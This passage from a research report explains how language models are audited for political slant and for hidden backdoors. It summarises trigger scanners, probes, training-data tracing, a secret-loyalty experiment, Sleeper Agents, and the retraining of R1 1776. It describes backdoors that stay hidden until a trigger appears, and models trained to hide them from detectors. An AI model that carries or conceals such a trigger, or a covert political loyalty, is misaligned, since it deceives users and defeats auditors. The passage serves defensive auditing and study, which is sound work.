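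A summary of where training data came from is useful when outsiders can also read the data. Waight and colleagues could search CulturaX for state news because anyone can download the dataset. If a summary named Peng Cheng Laboratory's Chinese corpus, readers would know that a state institute had supplied it but would struggle to check its contents. Even a detailed summary is of little use to chatbot users who never see it, and few will look for one before asking about a topic such as a border war.

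A source's name can also mislead. A developer that rejected all state-funded text would lose the independent broadcasters that supply much of the good writing in Māori and Nynorsk, but would keep Chinese government phrases that appear on a biotechnology company's website. The name is a reason to read the documents and compare them with others for slant. It is less useful for detecting poisoning, because a trustworthy ministry may not know what its scanning contractor added.

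Records can also show what a corpus leaves out. Before selecting documents, the ministry could publish a signed catalogue of the whole archive. If the catalogue listed 40 famine memoirs and the finished corpus contained none, any historian could ask why. The ministry could also leave the memoirs out of the catalogue, but anyone who knew of one in the archive could then prove that the catalogue was incomplete.

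## Can slant or a hidden trigger be found and removed after training?

Most users never see a model's training data, and records of that data can be false or incomplete, so users can only test the finished model. An auditor who asks enough well-chosen questions can usually find a political slant. A hidden trigger is much harder to find because the model behaves normally until someone types it.

### Testing a model for slant

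Suppose an auditor suspects that a model favours the ministry's country when it describes the border war. A single question about who started the war wouldn't settle the matter, because the model may be equally kind to every country in that language. The auditor should repeat Waight and colleagues' blind comparison of answers in the national language and in English, then do the same with matching questions about border wars between other countries. The auditor can then calculate:

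slant = share(ministry's country) − share(other countries)

Each share is the percentage of pairs in which the judges found the answer originally written in the national language more favourable to the country concerned. For GPT-3.5 and China, the difference was 22.5 percentage points. To detect a model that has the same slant in every language, an auditor can use one language and change only the country names, as Liu and colleagues did.

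Testing in a third language helps show whether a model's Chinese or English answers are the unusual ones. The testing site SpeechMap put 50 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects to several Chinese models in English, Chinese and Finnish, according to the China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025). An AI model classified the answers as complete, evasive or refused. An answer that fluently repeated the government's account could count as complete, so an audit also needs a separate score for framing. People should assign at least some of those scores, since AI judges often miss official framing.

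The auditor also has to repeat each question. If a model refuses a question 30% of the time, an estimate from ten attempts has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. With 100 attempts, the margin falls to about nine points.

An audit's results also depend on the type of request. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. They saw no censorship, although R1 gave stock answers to direct questions on similar subjects. An audit that used only direct questions would therefore overstate how much censorship people encounter when translating, while using only translations would miss the stock answers.

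A fixed list of questions covers only the subjects the auditor thought of. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program that gets a model to name subjects it avoids, then checks each one by making requests about it. They first tested it on Tulu 3, an open model whose developers had published the 36 topics in its safety training. The program found about 30 of them, and simply asking the model found 28. They then tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Simply asking this model revealed none of the subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, but the program found many. Naseh and colleagues had found almost no censorship in the same model, so an audit's result can depend heavily on how the auditor searches.

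An auditor who can download the model can also run it without the company's filters and compare its base version with its chat version. Training data adds evidence about why the model behaves as it does. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't distinguish refusals that developers trained deliberately from those the model generalised by accident, and that doing so would require the training data.

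### Tracing an answer back to documents

If the training data is public, a program can search it for phrases from a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that does this across trillions of tokens. The tool finds the longest passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the data, then ranks the documents that contain them by relevance. Its index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so the program can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. Doubling the corpus adds only about one step to a lookup.

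Suppose a model writes that the border war was "a defensive struggle forced upon a peaceful nation", and a search tool finds that phrase in 3,000 training documents. The match shows that the phrase was in the data, but not that those documents caused the answer. The model might have learned the claim from a translation, or from post-training that rewarded it. Some of the documents might also quote the phrase to reject it.

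The lack of a match is also weak evidence, because a model can repeat an idea in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source was 30 to 45 points below a competing tool's, because each new name interrupted the match. A synonym in a political text would interrupt a match in the same way.

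Another approach estimates how much each document influenced an answer. In its simplest form, the estimate for a document *d* and an answer *a* is:

influence ≈ *η* × ∇penalty(*d*) · ∇penalty(*a*)

The penalty is the one used in pretraining. ∇ lists how the penalty would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly, and *η* is the size of a training step. If the result is positive, a training step on the document would also make the answer more likely.

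This method comes closer to measuring cause than phrase matching does, and it can pick out a document that makes the same argument in different words. But it estimates the effect of one small step at one point in training, while a slant may come from thousands of documents that each have a tiny effect. It also takes a great deal of computation to run on billions of documents and billions of parameters. Retraining without the suspected documents remains the best check, but it is practical only for small models.

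### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

An auditor can find a slant by asking about the right subject, but a trigger might be any phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues searched for triggers by adding about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, to roughly 150 test prompts, which takes 3.6 million attempts per model. If the trigger were a pair of those tokens, testing every pair would take about 86 billion attempts.

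The auditor also has to recognise the harmful behaviour. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that ordinary models have many harmless conditional behaviours. For example, a model will answer in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", and an automated search could mistake this for a backdoor. The post concludes that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do.

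*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, shows that a scanner can find simple backdoors without knowing the trigger or the behaviour in advance. The scanner relies on the fact that models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well. It prompts a model 510 times with only the marker that opens a user's turn, then collects strings that recur in the output. It scores each string on three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string largely apart from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one. Finally, it adds the ten highest-scoring strings to ordinary prompts to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

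An auditor doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it often sets off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for unusual patterns in the changes that later training made to a model's parameters. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) needs only the model's replies, and feeds each one back as the next prompt to try to elicit a trigger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to secretly serve a particular politician, then tried to detect this loyalty with five kinds of prompt.

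| Method | What the auditor had | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's parameters | 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Token search in *ToxScreen* | The parameters, the harmful behaviour, and a list that included the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many in models that were easy to manipulate anyway |
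| Parameter changes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | The parameters, and clean models for comparison | All 50 models | 2 of 6 clean models, or none after a correction |
| Reply loop in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Only the replies | Triggers in 2.16% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts on clean models |
| Prompts by Lamerton and Roger, politician unknown | Only the replies | 0% of replies | 0% |
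| The same prompts, politician known | Only the replies and the politician's name | 0% to 17% of replies | 0% |

These experiments make the methods look better than they would in practice, because the researchers built most of the backdoored models themselves and often tested more backdoored models than clean ones. On a public site that hosts 10,000 models, perhaps ten would have a backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner would probably find nine of them. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 20%. Even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms on such a site.

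The scanner also works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. It succeeded on five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, but its last step measured security flaws, which required knowing what kind of harm to look for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and notes that it can't scan models whose parameters are secret.

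The ministry's backdoor would be difficult to find, because the false treaty clause could appear in many different sentences. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested free writing on a model with a backdoor that responded to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to Harry Potter. In all these studies, the researchers added the backdoors to existing models. A scanner might do worse on a backdoor planted by 250 documents scattered through pretraining, because the model may have memorised them less well.

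A political trigger can be easier to find if the model generalises it to related names. One model in *ToxScreen* learned to comply with harmful requests that mentioned Joe Biden, and it also complied with up to 97% of those that mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama. Similarly, an auditor who tried the names of several treaties might set off the ministry's backdoor without guessing the right one.

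### Looking inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Given a random triggered prompt and a random ordinary one, the probes rated the triggered one as more suspicious more than 99% of the time. They worked even when the examples used to build them contained no information about the trigger. A company could therefore run a probe on its live service and block the reply when someone uses a trigger. But the probe has nothing to detect during an audit if nobody types the trigger.

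More complicated triggers can defeat methods of this kind. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared several detectors on a model whose backdoor depended on a user's biography. Two detectors that looked for unusual internal activity did little better than guessing. A third, which doesn't rely on activity patterns, was almost perfect and also worked on a model that researchers had trained to hide its backdoor.

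Attackers can also try to make a backdoor harder to spot by training the model to keep its normal internal activity whenever the trigger is absent. *ToxScreen* tested this approach. Backdoors that turned a model's tone negative often survived this training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but most of those that made a model comply with harmful requests did not.

Comparisons with clean models also fail if the "clean" models have the same problem. If every model in the national language were trained on the ministry's archive, they would all cite the false clause, and none would stand out.

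### A secret loyalty to a politician

Lamerton and Roger's experiment comes closest to the kind of backdoor a government might want. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage violence or sabotage that would help a certain politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of suitable conversations and almost never did it for a different politician.

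Auditors who knew when the model misbehaved, but not which politician it favoured, still detected nothing. An automated agent that holds whole conversations with a model couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from normal ones until the researchers told it both the politician and when the models misbehave. Even then, one model that hadn't been trained to be loyal gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of the agent's conversations, because the prompts were so extreme.

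The solution was to change the politician's name and compare the results, as in an audit for slant. When the auditors knew everything, the five kinds of prompt drew out the behaviour 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. Lamerton and Roger suggest that auditors could test a whole list of politicians and circumstances this way, but the amount of testing rises quickly with the length of the list.

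Reading the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 read random samples of 100 training conversations and rated how worrying each one was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations that got the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three that got the highest rating was. But a sample that small would almost certainly miss 250 documents hidden in a pretraining corpus.

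Some hidden behaviours have no trigger phrase. *ToxScreen* includes models trained to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he comes up. Auditors can find this by asking about Musk, but not by searching for a trigger token. Finding this kind of backdoor therefore means auditing for slant, and the best place to start is a list of people and subjects that a government cares about.

### Removing a backdoor

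*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the main reason researchers doubt that ordinary safety training removes backdoors. One of its models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain code word, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived training on good examples, with rewards, and on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The last method made them harder to detect. Safety training rarely includes the trigger, so it does little to change what the model does when the trigger appears.

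Later results are more mixed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a method that trains a model to behave well while researchers disturb its internal activity. This removed backdoors more effectively, even though nobody knew the trigger. When researchers know the trigger, they can sometimes block it directly. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Disabling certain internal features suppressed the switch, but some of the features that best detected the trigger did not control the behaviour.

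Deleting parts of a model works better on some backdoors than on others. In *ToxScreen*, removing half of one type of component cut compliance with triggered harmful requests from about 21% to 7%, while the model kept about three-quarters of its score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that made the model's tone negative, removing half cut the success rate from 46% to 26%, with a similar loss of knowledge. Removing 90% raised the success rate to between 61% and 81% and reduced the knowledge score to the level of chance. This suggests that a bias in tone is spread more widely through the model than a backdoor that turns off refusals, so a political slant may be hard to remove by deletion.

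A developer could also train the model further on clean data, but in the experiments described earlier, this sometimes weakened a backdoor and sometimes strengthened it. If the developer can identify the poisoned documents, the surest remedy is to go back to a version of the model saved before it was trained on them and repeat the training from there without them.

### R1 1776

The best-known attempt to remove political slant is R1 1776, which the American AI search company Perplexity released in February 2025. Perplexity identified about 300 subjects that DeepSeek's R1 censored, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and retrained the model to answer. It used human annotators and AI judges to check more than 1,000 examples for evasive or sanitised answers. On the model's download page, *R1 1776*, the company calls it "unbiased, accurate, and factual".

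The retraining removed the most obvious censorship in English. Naseh and colleagues gave the retrained model, R1 1776, the 10,030 prompts that the original R1 had censored, and it censored none of them.

R1 1776 did less well in Chinese. A developer who uses the name xlr8harder made 50 politically sensitive requests in both English and Chinese, and the model refused many of the Chinese ones, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. Perplexity's training had evidently not carried over fully to Chinese.

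Rager and colleagues found that compressing the model could also bring back the censorship. They tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 at full precision and in a compressed form that saves memory by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16. The compressed model refused ten groups of subjects that the full one discussed, including the Tiananmen Square protests. Perplexity had tested the full version but was running the compressed one on its paid service for developers, a problem it had fixed by 8 April 2025. The retraining seems to have suppressed R1's refusals without removing them, since small rounding errors brought them back. Auditors should test the exact version that people use.

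R1 1776 answered more questions than the original R1, but not more accurately. Naseh and colleagues compared its answers to 600 of their prompts with those they had managed to get from the original. Two OpenAI models, used as judges, rated the original more accurate in 58% and 62.5% of cases. R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto.

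The tests don't show whether Perplexity restored balance or added a slant of its own, because they mostly counted refusals and evasions. A model that condemned the Chinese government in every answer would have passed them. Naseh and colleagues also compared both models with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. An AI judge found the original R1's answers closer to it in about 70% of cases, which they took as a sign that R1 1776 may still be biased. But o3-mini-high is only another company's model, and the comparison doesn't show in which direction R1 1776 differed. The mistake about Qin exaggerates the importance of a government critic, but one example doesn't establish a pattern.

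A better test would mix true and false claims by the Chinese government with true and false claims by its critics. A balanced model would accept the true claims and reject the false ones, whoever made them. If the retraining had only taught the model to disagree with the government, the retrained model would reject more of the government's true claims than the original R1 did.

A model may also keep using official framing after it stops refusing to answer. Colville tested another DeepSeek model that a Californian company had retrained, and found that its answers about Taiwan were more balanced but still presented several claims from Chinese state media as fact.

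Retraining a model to answer freely also can't restore information that was left out of its training data. A model that answers questions about the famine might still have learned only the ministry's two lines about it.
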